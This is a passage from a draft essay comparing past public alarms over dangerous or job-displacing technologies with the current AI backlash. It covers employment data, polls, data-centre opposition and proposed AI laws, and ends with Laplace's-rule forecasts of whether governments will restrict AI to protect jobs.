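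This is an unpublished first draft with only 36 yearly observations, and the new pumps spread just before the law, so they may explain part of the drop. The gap between the trend and the actual figures had also narrowed by 1860. Even so, the drop is large and begins when inspections did. Contemporaries hardly noticed it. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained that a great many accidents had happened since the law took effect in January. By the economists' count, explosions on the western rivers killed ten people that year, the fewest since 1832. Inspections did not end the danger, though, and in 1865 the Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,500 people.

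Langlois and colleagues think Burke was wrong to describe the unregulated rivers as a failure, because steamboat travel was getting safer per mile long before Congress did anything useful. Mashaw questions another part of Burke's account. He finds that members of Congress doubted whether they knew enough about boilers, but he finds little sign that they doubted their power to regulate steamboats. Both criticisms fit the hypothesis fairly well, since lawmakers did nothing in the 1820s, when travel was most dangerous per mile, and acted once single disasters had become big enough to fill the newspapers.

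### British factory boilers

Factory boilers in Britain burst too, killing 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Between 1863 and 1868 they killed 390 people, while railway accidents killed 244 passengers. Parliament had already regulated steam on railways and passenger ships, but it did not require factory boilers to be inspected in those decades. Bartrip (1980) tries to explain why in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*.

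The engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester in 1855 whose inspectors checked its members' boilers. He wanted to make boilers safer and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon offered a similar service. When MPs introduced bills for compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870, the insurers lobbied against them. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then advised against compulsion. Most victims of boiler accidents were workers, but the trade unions did not take up the subject until the mid-1870s.

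Private inspection covered at most a fifth of British boilers in 1870. An Act of 1882 finally let the government hold an inquiry after an explosion, but not inspect a boiler beforehand. By then deaths were falling, probably because of stronger steel and better riveting, and in the mid-1880s about 30 people died each year. So even visible accidents that killed hundreds of people were not enough to produce a strong law.

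### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out of the laboratory.

On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers to put off the riskiest experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested but everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, to restart the work under strict guidelines.

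The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned those principles into rules in June 1976. Riskier experiments required more tightly sealed laboratories, and some also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the day the rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council asked for a pause, appointed a panel of residents to study the question, and in 1977 allowed the work under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that year, but none passed.

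The feared dangers did not appear, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval. The episode probably delayed the field by two or three years at most.

Recombinant DNA had not hurt anyone, yet the NIH issued rules two years after scientists warned of the danger in a letter. The same scientists drafted the proposed rules, so a proposal was ready when the public began to worry. The NIH could enforce the rules through its research grants, without a new law from Congress.

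### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and about half its core melted. Little radiation escaped, and official studies found no deaths from it. Orders for new American reactors had already fallen sharply before the accident, though people often date the end of American reactor building to that day. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 through 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

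The causes were mostly financial. US electricity use had been growing about 7% a year, but that growth rate roughly halved after the 1973 oil shock. Utilities had ordered more power stations than they needed, while interest rates and building costs were rising. Opponents of nuclear power had also won some changes before the accident. Critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and in 1974 Congress split it up. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government found a way to dispose of the waste. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of about one percentage point, never to switch on a reactor they had already built.

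The accident changed safety rules quickly. Regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, then required better operator training and evacuation plans for the surrounding area. Within nine months the industry had set up its own inspection body. The changes made unfinished reactors more expensive and probably led utilities to cancel some of them. But utilities went on completing others, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

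The same accident also had different effects in different countries. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last in 2023, while France kept more than fifty running. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a plan from 2000 to close its reactors, whereas France got most of its electricity from nuclear power.

### Genetically modified crops

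American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996. Scientists had added genes that let the plants survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that ate them. More than 90% of the American acreage of those three crops is now genetically modified, and Brazil and Argentina grow them widely too.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. When the first shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe that autumn, Europeans had little reason to believe officials who said they were harmless. British supermarkets took modified ingredients out of their own products. European governments approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004, when strict rules on labelling and tracing were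 in force. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the crops individually, and more than half of them did. European farmers grow one modified maize, mostly in Spain.

Large scientific reviews have found no evidence that eating genetically modified crops is more dangerous than eating ordinary ones. The earlier visible accident involved beef, not modified crops. European livestock also eat imported soya, most of it modified, so the restrictions constrain farmers more than they change what enters the food chain.

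### Why the cases are hard to compare

Accidents were neither necessary nor sufficient for new rules. The NIH and the European governments acted without one, and the British Parliament did not act while hundreds of people died. But alarm about danger did produce lasting rules that bound the owners of machines, which alarm about jobs almost never did. After 1852, steamboat owners had to satisfy an inspector, whereas the thirty-hour bill failed and the Recovery Act's limits on machinery soon lapsed.

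Cost may explain this better than accidents do. An owner who bought a stronger boiler could keep running the steamboat, and rivals had to buy one too. A rule protecting weavers from the power loom would have had to remove the reason for buying the loom.

Other possible causes varied along with the accidents. Organised experts wrote the rules for recombinant DNA, while those in Manchester tried to keep the government out. American utilities could burn coal instead of uranium, and European shoppers could buy ordinary soya at much the same price, so caution cost them little. With five technologies and at least four possible causes, nobody can say how much each cause mattered. The selection is also biased. Historians write about the Moselle because a law followed, and a machine that killed people for decades without leading to a law is easier to forget.

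### Does alarm make bad law?

A different objection is that rules made in fear are usually bad. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Lawmakers can't know how a young technology will develop, so the detailed rules they write soon go out of date. Established companies have the most at stake and the best lobbyists, and they shape the rules to keep newcomers out. Dickinson would rather let judges apply the old general law, under which anyone who carelessly hurts another person must pay, whatever tool was involved.

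The examples, which include novels, comics, film, radio and video games, are better evidence of panic than of hasty law. British critics around 1800 warned that novels would corrupt women, but Dickinson names no statute that followed. In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, a Senate subcommittee held hearings. To head off regulation, publishers adopted a code that kept violence and nudity out of comics for decades, so the threat of a law did real damage even though Congress didn't pass one. Video-game makers introduced age ratings in 1994 after similar hearings, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children.

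Elevators are closer to AI, because they could kill people. Dickinson writes that a New York department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857 and removed it because customers would not use it. Legislators later wrote rules on ropes, brakes and operators. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and the operators' union was campaigning to keep unlicensed people out of the job. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and women complained that the real purpose was to give the jobs to men. These are good examples of insiders using safety for their own ends. But a rule that an elevator must have a working brake seems sensible, and Dickinson concedes that foolish standards are not the main danger.

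Steamboats are a hard case for this argument, because Congress tried something like Dickinson's remedy first. The 1838 law relied mostly on lawsuits and prosecutions, and made negligence easier to prove. But juries would not convict, owners could not pay, and by 1842 insurers had stopped covering boiler explosions. The detailed rules of 1852 worked better. In Britain, the general law did even less for injured factory workers, who could not recover damages if a fellow employee had caused the accident.

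Dickinson is right that Congress makes technical mistakes when it acts in a hurry. The 1838 law, passed less than three months after the Moselle disaster, required iron rods or chains in place of the hemp ropes that usually connected the wheel to the rudder. The rods and chains made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. Established firms also influenced the later law. Congress gave western owners the better inspection system they had asked for and stopped treating an explosion as evidence of negligence. Deaths fell despite the firms' influence. In Britain, established firms succeeded in preventing a law, which Dickinson's account of lobbying doesn't allow for.

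European crop rules fit the argument best. Winning approval for a new crop takes years of tests and a great deal of money, which only the largest seed companies can easily afford. The rules have also been slow to change, although the feared harm has not appeared. The NIH loosened its guidelines within a few years because one agency had written them and could revise them as evidence came in. To change the European rules, ministers had to agree with one another, and many answered to voters who still didn't want the crops.

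## Whether AI breaks the pattern

Earlier machines such as looms, threshing machines and dial telephones each did one kind of work, so people who lost that work could at least look for another kind. Writers who think this history is a poor guide to AI expect AI to take over the other kinds of work too.

A reader commenting on Transformer's forecast that the backlash will fail made this case. A scribe displaced by the printing press could still think for a living, and a weaver could still work in a mill. AI does the analysing and writing that skilled people had left to sell. The compensation effect also depends on new trades hiring people, and AI may learn those trades as fast as people do.

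After American telephone exchanges adopted dialing, many young women who would once have worked a switchboard became typists and secretaries. Software now answers calls, drafts letters and manages calendars, so the same technology could replace both switchboard work and the office jobs that were the usual alternative.

### Have people said this before?

The Triple Revolution memorandum and Herbert Simon both claimed in the 1960s that the latest machines were unlike all earlier ones. Claims of this kind are part of the pattern and deserve suspicion for that reason.

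But Simon was wrong about how soon machines would match people, which tells us little about the machines that exist now. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished tasks 56% faster. In another, an AI assistant in a call centre helped novices resolve 30% more problems an hour but did nothing for the most skilled staff. Both experiments tested AI as a helper, which can raise demand for the people it helps, and both used older systems. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, has said that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If that is right, nearly all the evidence from before 2026 concerns weaker systems.

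Another reply is that the new jobs will be ones that AI can't easily do. In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, many of them in healthcare, construction and management. They also estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in shrinking occupations may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Weavers displaced by machines had similar trouble moving into new work. The forecast also assumes that robots won't take over work in hospitals and on building sites in the next ten years.

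### Who is exposed, and who is warning them

Earlier machines mostly threatened people with little power, while AI threatens lawyers, doctors and journalists. Professionals might therefore win the protection that the Luddites could not. Transformer adds that many of the graduates who now complain about AI barely noticed supermarket self-checkouts.

The McKinsey figures complicate this, because more than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, mainly in offices, shops and transport. Clerks and cashiers may lose most of the jobs even if professionals protest the most. Professionals' influence could also hurt the clerks, because around 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A profession that tightens its licensing rules to keep out AI may also keep out displaced clerks, much as a guild did.

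The companies that build AI also warn about it, which a mill owner in 1812 probably would not have done about his machines. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption to the American job market that Anthropic has since outlined.

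John Snyder's warning to the Senate in 1963 and the biologists' call for a pause in gene splicing are later precedents, though. More of the industry's leading people now give such warnings, and they do so more loudly.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that AI companies' warnings are a kind of advertising, because a company that says its product could destroy civilisation also implies that the product is immensely powerful and so worth investing in. It calls the result an inverted moral panic, because the alarm starts with the people selling the product, when it usually starts with respectable people who are frightened of outsiders. The industry's recent behaviour doesn't entirely fit this theory. According to AllSides' *When Americans Get Nervous About the Future* (2026), a column by the political analyst Dan Schnur, Amodei and Sam Altman, who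 runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have toned down their language because frightening the public might be bad for business. Altman has also said that he expected more job displacement by now. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and he has at least as much to gain from investors' enthusiasm.

The last difference is the speed of adoption. The columnist Adrian Wooldridge points out that many ordinary Americans waited four decades for electricity after Edison's first public demonstration in 1879, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its launch in November 2022. But a firm can use a chatbot without reorganising around it. About 20% of American firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau, and most of those use it for only a few things.

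Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* measured how fast the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. It changed only slightly faster than in the early years of office computers and the internet, and the change had begun to speed up before ChatGPT. The comparison ends in the summer of 2025, so it shows only that AI's early effects resemble those of earlier technologies, and computers took decades to change offices.

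### The white-collar shortfall

Economists call a job exposed to AI if AI could save the worker a lot of time on a large part of it. The table compares white-collar or highly exposed American workers with other workers. The job totals come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the non-profit RAISE US, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The figures for young workers come from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from the company ADP. The unemployment rates are SIEPR's.

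| | White-collar or highly exposed workers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs since April 2023 | down about 700,000 | up 4.4 million |
| Employment at ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | down about 11% | up about 10% |
| Unemployment rate since 2022, all ages | up 0.77 points | up 0.85 points |

The Burning Glass report's headline figure is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. There are 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. Most of the shortfall comes from people not being hired, so little of it shows up as layoffs.

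The size of a shortfall measured against a trend depends heavily on the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, gets twice the number by estimating what employment in five industries, including finance, information and professional services, would be if generative AI had never arrived. The November report also acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may account for part of the gap.

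This looks a lot like the 1920s, when American factories made more goods with fewer people while shops and services hired. The net loss of a million jobs that David Weintraub found in factories, railways and mines was about 2% of the labour force at the time. The fall of 700,000 white-collar jobs is about 0.4% of today's labour force. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) similarly notes that big sectors have often shed jobs in a healthy economy, but adds that these particular sectors usually do so only in recessions. That is a reason to think something new is happening to them, whether or not it is AI.

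### Young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put employment of young workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. If employment is at 89% of its old level in the exposed occupations and 110% elsewhere, about half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

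They do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for education, some of it predates widespread use of AI, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The timing also makes any effect of AI hard to separate from other causes. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and software firms that had hired too many people in the pandemic stopped hiring.

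Remote work is the strongest rival explanation for the fall in entry-level jobs. Juniors are harder to train remotely, so firms that went remote may prefer experienced workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries, in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. The two effects are very hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with (the correlation was 0.7). According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, often to nothing measurable, when a study accounts for both. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work and still found a gap.

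Comparing firms avoids some of this problem, because two software companies face the same interest rates. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that firms that adopt AI hire fewer early-career workers but don't dismiss more of their existing staff. The wider downturn explains at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. AI therefore accounts for some of the drop, but less than the raw figures suggest, and a graduate turned away by one firm may still find work at another.

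*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that AI exposure reduced initial employment by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates from the most exposed subjects. They earn less partly because more of them start out in lower-paying industries. Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared it with earlier summers, since graduates' unemployment always rises in June, and with the rates for older graduates and for young people without degrees. They still found no significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

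Both results can be true, because a law graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but has much lower pay in the Census Bureau's. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether an occupation's work can be done remotely, which fits the rival explanation.

If the effect on the young is real, it is the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators. Existing workers have mostly kept their jobs so far, while newcomers are having trouble. The losses are therefore hard to trace to particular people, which may be one reason alarm about jobs has not yet produced much organised protest by workers.

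A firm that stops hiring juniors may also have no seniors fifteen years later. In a survey reported by *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were less willing to use AI instead of a new recruit when the work was complex, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The simple tasks on which juniors learn are therefore likely to be automated first.

### Signs of new work

If the optimists' mechanism is at work, it should also show up in the data. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports about 20% more start-ups in industries where AI can do more of the tasks. But up to the first quarter of 2026, new workplaces in those industries had not added more jobs than others in their sectors, and existing workplaces had not lost more.

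People start businesses before they hire staff, so this is roughly what one would see if the compensation effect were on its way, but also if AI let founders do without staff. SIEPR mentions a study in which firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10% over two years, but growing firms buy more of everything, so AI may not have caused the increase. The totals fit the earlier episodes well, since no wave of alarm has yet coincided with a fall in total employment that machines clearly caused.

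### What the polls asked

American opinion of AI has worsened quickly. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reported that more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. Wooldridge cites a poll in which 40% feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier.

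Few of these questions separate one fear from another. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about a job, an electricity bill, a child's homework or the end of the world. Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, lists existential risk, job losses and energy use as reasons why voters around the world have soured on AI. Only the question about losing a job measures alarm about work alone, and it asks about "technology", which includes much more than AI.

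The polls also measure how many people are worried, which is different from how much they care, as the 2016 American election survey showed for automation. People can agree that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, so a better test is whether voters put AI above prices or healthcare when they choose a candidate.

People in some other countries are more cheerful about AI than Americans are. In Stanford's international survey, 38% of Americans said products using AI excite them, compared with 81% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia. The share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% to 59% in 2025. Schnur connects the American mood with distrust of politicians. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among 30 countries, which averaged 54%. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, blames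 the technology companies' past. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), he says many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of their experience over the last twenty years.

If Persily is right, this departs from the usual pattern, in which the many people who gain from a machine ignore the few who lose. People can ignore the losers only if they expect to gain themselves. Schnur goes too far in writing that Americans have never before been more worried than excited about a new technology. The claim can't be checked as far back as the power loom, because no one polled Americans about it, and alarm about machines in the 1930s was strong enough to reach the president.

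### Data centres

Farm labourers could smash the threshing machines that replaced them, but a clerk who is never hired because of AI has no machine to attack. People can still oppose the data centres where AI runs, which are large windowless buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and water. According to Wooldridge, local opponents blocked or stalled 48 data-centre projects in 2025, together worth $156 billion. Axios, citing the research service Heatmap Pro, reports a record number of cancellations in the first three months of 2026. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called public opposition a "binding constraint" on building data centres.

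Some of those projects would have failed anyway, like many of the American reactors of the 1970s. A developer who can't get a grid connection may blame local opposition instead.

Even so, opposition to data centres is the part of the AI backlash least like the Luddites, because the opponents have legal power. A town council can refuse a building permit. Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted data-centre construction. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium. As with the guilds, though, a builder can go to the next town, and people can use a data centre just as easily from a distant city.

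It is much less clear that the opponents are trying to stop AI. Schnur lists their complaints as energy costs, traffic and the environment, which makes them more like people opposing a motorway than croppers who wanted a shearing frame pulled down. But some may object to AI itself and be opposing the one part of it that their council controls. Their choice of target is therefore weak evidence of their motive, as it was in the Swing riots.

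There has been some violence. In April 2026 police in San Francisco allegedly found a man with a jug of kerosene and a list of AI executives' names and addresses, including Altman's. The same month somebody fired 13 rounds into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". In Amsterdam activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction, and in Montreal vandals attacked Mila, an AI research institute. Peaceful protests have taken place in India, Britain and France. These incidents and protests have been scattered, and far smaller than the Swing riots.

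Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 midterm elections, and polls that year found that most Americans opposed building more. The industry took part in the elections too. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by Andreessen's firm and by OpenAI's president, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The early twentieth-century alarms had no close parallel to makers of the same technology funding both sides of the debate over regulating it.

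### What politicians talk about

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used an AI model to find those about AI and work. They found 5,317, about one in 285. The share of speeches on AI that touched on work rose from about 18% in 2023 to almost 34% by early 2026, but even then speeches about AI and work made up well under 1% of debate.

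Of the responses politicians proposed, 55% were to promote or invest in AI, 22% to regulate or restrict it, 21% to train people and only 2% to compensate those who lost out. Speakers from governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than those in opposition, and roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a view called it a threat to work. These figures cover speeches rather than laws, and the model may have misclassified some, although its selection of relevant speeches matched a human reader's in 98% of the cases checked.

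This fits the earlier record closely, above all the British response to the microchip.

Private money is paying for part of the training this time. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training, working with four states and with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. That is about $45 for each of the 11 million people who McKinsey thinks may have to change occupation. The group's co-founder Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). In 1962, Congress funded retraining itself and did not ask the companies that made the machines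 to pay.

The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather maintain full employment than pay people for lost jobs. He would use some of the gains from AI to create work in caregiving, education and public services. The automation commission proposed much the same in 1966.

### Laws about safety, and laws about jobs

Most proposed AI laws concern danger. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had introduced three main proposals on the most advanced systems, but none had been enacted. According to a comparison that month in Transformer, all three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced system. The third proposal, the draft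 SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their systems do.

Requiring approval before release is much like the rule Congress imposed on steamboat boilers in 1852. Legislators introduced the AI bills without a disaster like the Moselle explosion, so in that respect the bills are closer to the history of recombinant DNA. But AI companies pay for their own research, so no agency can bind them through grants, as the NIH did with researchers, and binding them requires a law.

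Some states already have. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York adopted a similar one that December. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of alarm, because its list of high-risk uses includes software that screens job applicants or monitors staff. The EU has since delayed the rules for those uses by 16 months, to December 2027, before they had begun to apply. European governments were slower to loosen their rules on modified crops.

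President Trump's remarks on AI have shifted. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as the United States didn't fall far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the country opposed "any form of robust regulation". Wooldridge had already described this as fiery words followed by letting the companies do as they like. The task force has a precedent in President Johnson's automation commission.

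Alarm about jobs has produced much less legislation. Since 2025, New York's form for announcing a mass layoff has included a question about whether automation was a cause, a modest successor to Senator Wagner's bill for better unemployment figures. Employers don't have to file the form if they only hire fewer graduates.

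## What can be forecast from so few cases

To estimate the chance that a government will limit firms' use of AI, rather than only add a question to a layoff form, a forecaster can count how many of the six waves of alarm about jobs led to a limit on the machine. The forecast needs a deadline, a named government and a motive, or people will argue afterwards about whether it came true. For example, a forecaster could ask whether the American government will, before the end of 2031, try to protect jobs by limiting how private employers use AI.

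### Six cases and Laplace's rule

On a strict reading, none of the six waves produced such a limit, but six cases are too few to show that one is impossible. If one wave in ten led to such a limit, there would still be a 53% chance of seeing none in six waves.

Forecasters often handle this with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It puts the chance of a success in the next case at

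(successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

The rule assumes that before we look at any cases, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Six failures count heavily against high rates and only slightly against low ones, and the average rate, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 1/8, or 12.5%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record gives the same answer.

| What counts as restricting machines to save jobs | Successes in six | Estimate | 90% interval for the underlying rate |
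|---|---|---|---|
| Only a national rule that bound private employers and aimed to save jobs | 0 | 12.5% | 1–35% |
| Also the American limits of 1933–35 | 1 | 25% | 5–52% |
| Also local advice against threshing machines in 1830 and South Korea's tax change in 2017 | 3 | 50% | 23–77% |

The intervals are wide because there are only six cases. They don't account for uncertainty about what to count, and that choice moves the estimate from 12.5% to 50%.

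### Coding the 1930s

The Recovery Act's codes limited machine hours in cotton mills, but the reason seems to have been overcapacity. *Codes of Fair Competition*, the government's collection of the codes, lists orders from the winter of 1933–34 that cut machine hours further for particular groups of mills, such as makers of fine goods and wide bed sheeting. Regulators who adjust limits product by product are probably trying to match output to demand.

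Another part of the same Act was meant to save jobs by requiring contractors to use human labour instead of machinery wherever practicable, but it applied only to federally funded public works. The codes bound private firms but were not meant to save jobs. Neither measure did both, so the strict count is zero. A forecaster who counts the 1930s as half a success gets 19%.

The other two additions are weaker. In November 1830 some Norfolk magistrates urged farmers to give up their threshing machines, and the Home Secretary soon rebuked magistrates for such advice. South Korea only made automated equipment a little more expensive to buy. I would leave both out, but a journalist looking for precedents might well include them.

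Changing "the American government" to "a major government" matters as much. If Washington, London and Brussels each have a separate chance to act and share the same unknown rate, the rule gives a 30% chance that at least one of them acts when the record contains no success, and 53% when it contains one. The true figures should be lower, because governments copy one another.

### Waves or years

The calculation treats a whole wave as one trial, so it assumes that the current wave will last until about 2031. That would make it nine years long, longer than four of the six. Counting each year as a trial instead would change the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade if the past decade counts as one trial, and 48%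 if it counts as ten one-year trials.

They propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. If an event has happened S times in T years, the chance that it doesn't happen in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−(S+1).

Applied to all 215 years since 1811, this method gives a 2% chance of a restriction in the next five years if there have been none so far, 4.5% if there has been one, and 9% if there have been three. These figures are far below the earlier ones because most of those 215 years were quiet, and governments don't restrict machines when nobody is worried about them. The fairer comparison for 2026 seems to be the 47 or so years of alarm, including the last four, which give about 10% with no past restriction and 18% with one.

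The estimate also depends on the starting date. Someone who starts the record in 1933 because the first limits appeared that year is certain to find a success at the start, and shouldn't count it. Counting it would raise the five-year estimate from 5% to 10%.

Laplace's rule also tends to overstate the chance of things that have never happened, as the LessWrong essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, and hardly anyone in 1811 would have given even odds that Parliament would ban a profitable machine. The essay suggests choosing a more sensible starting figure and adjusting it to fit the cases. If the starting figure is one in ten, six failures lower it to one in sixteen, or about 6%. But someone who remembered how often princes had banned machines for the guilds might have started well above one in ten. Zabell (1989) lists Keynes among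 the critics who ridiculed the rule.

### A commission or a training programme

Governments responded to past alarms with milder measures more often. The next table shows whether each alarm led the government to study the problem or train people for it.

| What counts as a response | Successes in six | Estimate | 90% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national programme to retrain people who had lost their jobs | 1 | 25% | 5–52% |
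| Also an official commission, or a training programme for others, prompted largely by the alarm | 3 | 50% | 23–77% |
| Also any parliamentary inquiry into the workers' grievances | 5 | 75% | 48–95% |

Only the American training law of 1962 counts as a success under the strict definition. The middle row adds Britain's computer programme for schools and the committee on employment statistics for which Ewan Clague wrote his memorandum on machines. The last row adds the committee that heard the Nottinghamshire knitters and the inquiry that followed the Swing riots. The robot scare of 2013–19 is the only one that produced nothing that clearly qualifies.

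The loosest version of the forecast may already have come true for AI. In April 2025 President Trump created a White House task force on AI education, much as Britain had turned to schools in 1980. A more useful forecast would be stricter, such as that by the end of 2031 Congress will pay to retrain workers displaced by AI. The strict row gives that a 25% chance, which is probably too low, because experts and the public both support retraining. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, and that the public supported it too, along with a job guarantee and a universal basic income. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, all party families mentioned training at similar rates, so a change of government shouldn't matter much.

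### What the six cases leave out

Historians remember these six episodes mostly because something dramatic happened, such as a riot or a presidential speech. This could bias the estimates in either direction. The American musicians' union campaigned against recorded sound in cinemas around 1930 and got no law. Adding that quiet alarm lowers the estimate for restrictions from 12.5% to 11%. On the other hand, New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 with no national alarm, and the ban still keeps attendants in work. It was only a state law and its official purpose was safety, but a list of famous scares leaves out quiet successes like this.

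Machines that people gave up early are missing as well. Transformer supports its forecast with complaints about looms, writing, newspapers, radio, television and smartphones, all of which are familiar because they spread. Any list of familiar technologies will suggest that resistance fails, because it leaves out the ones that resistance stopped.

The cases also influenced one another. Fear of another Depression led to the creation of the Council of Economic Advisers, which pressed for the tax cut of 1964, and later opponents of machines had to contend with being called Luddites. If the six cases are only as informative as three independent ones, the estimate after zero successes is 20% and the interval extends to 53%.

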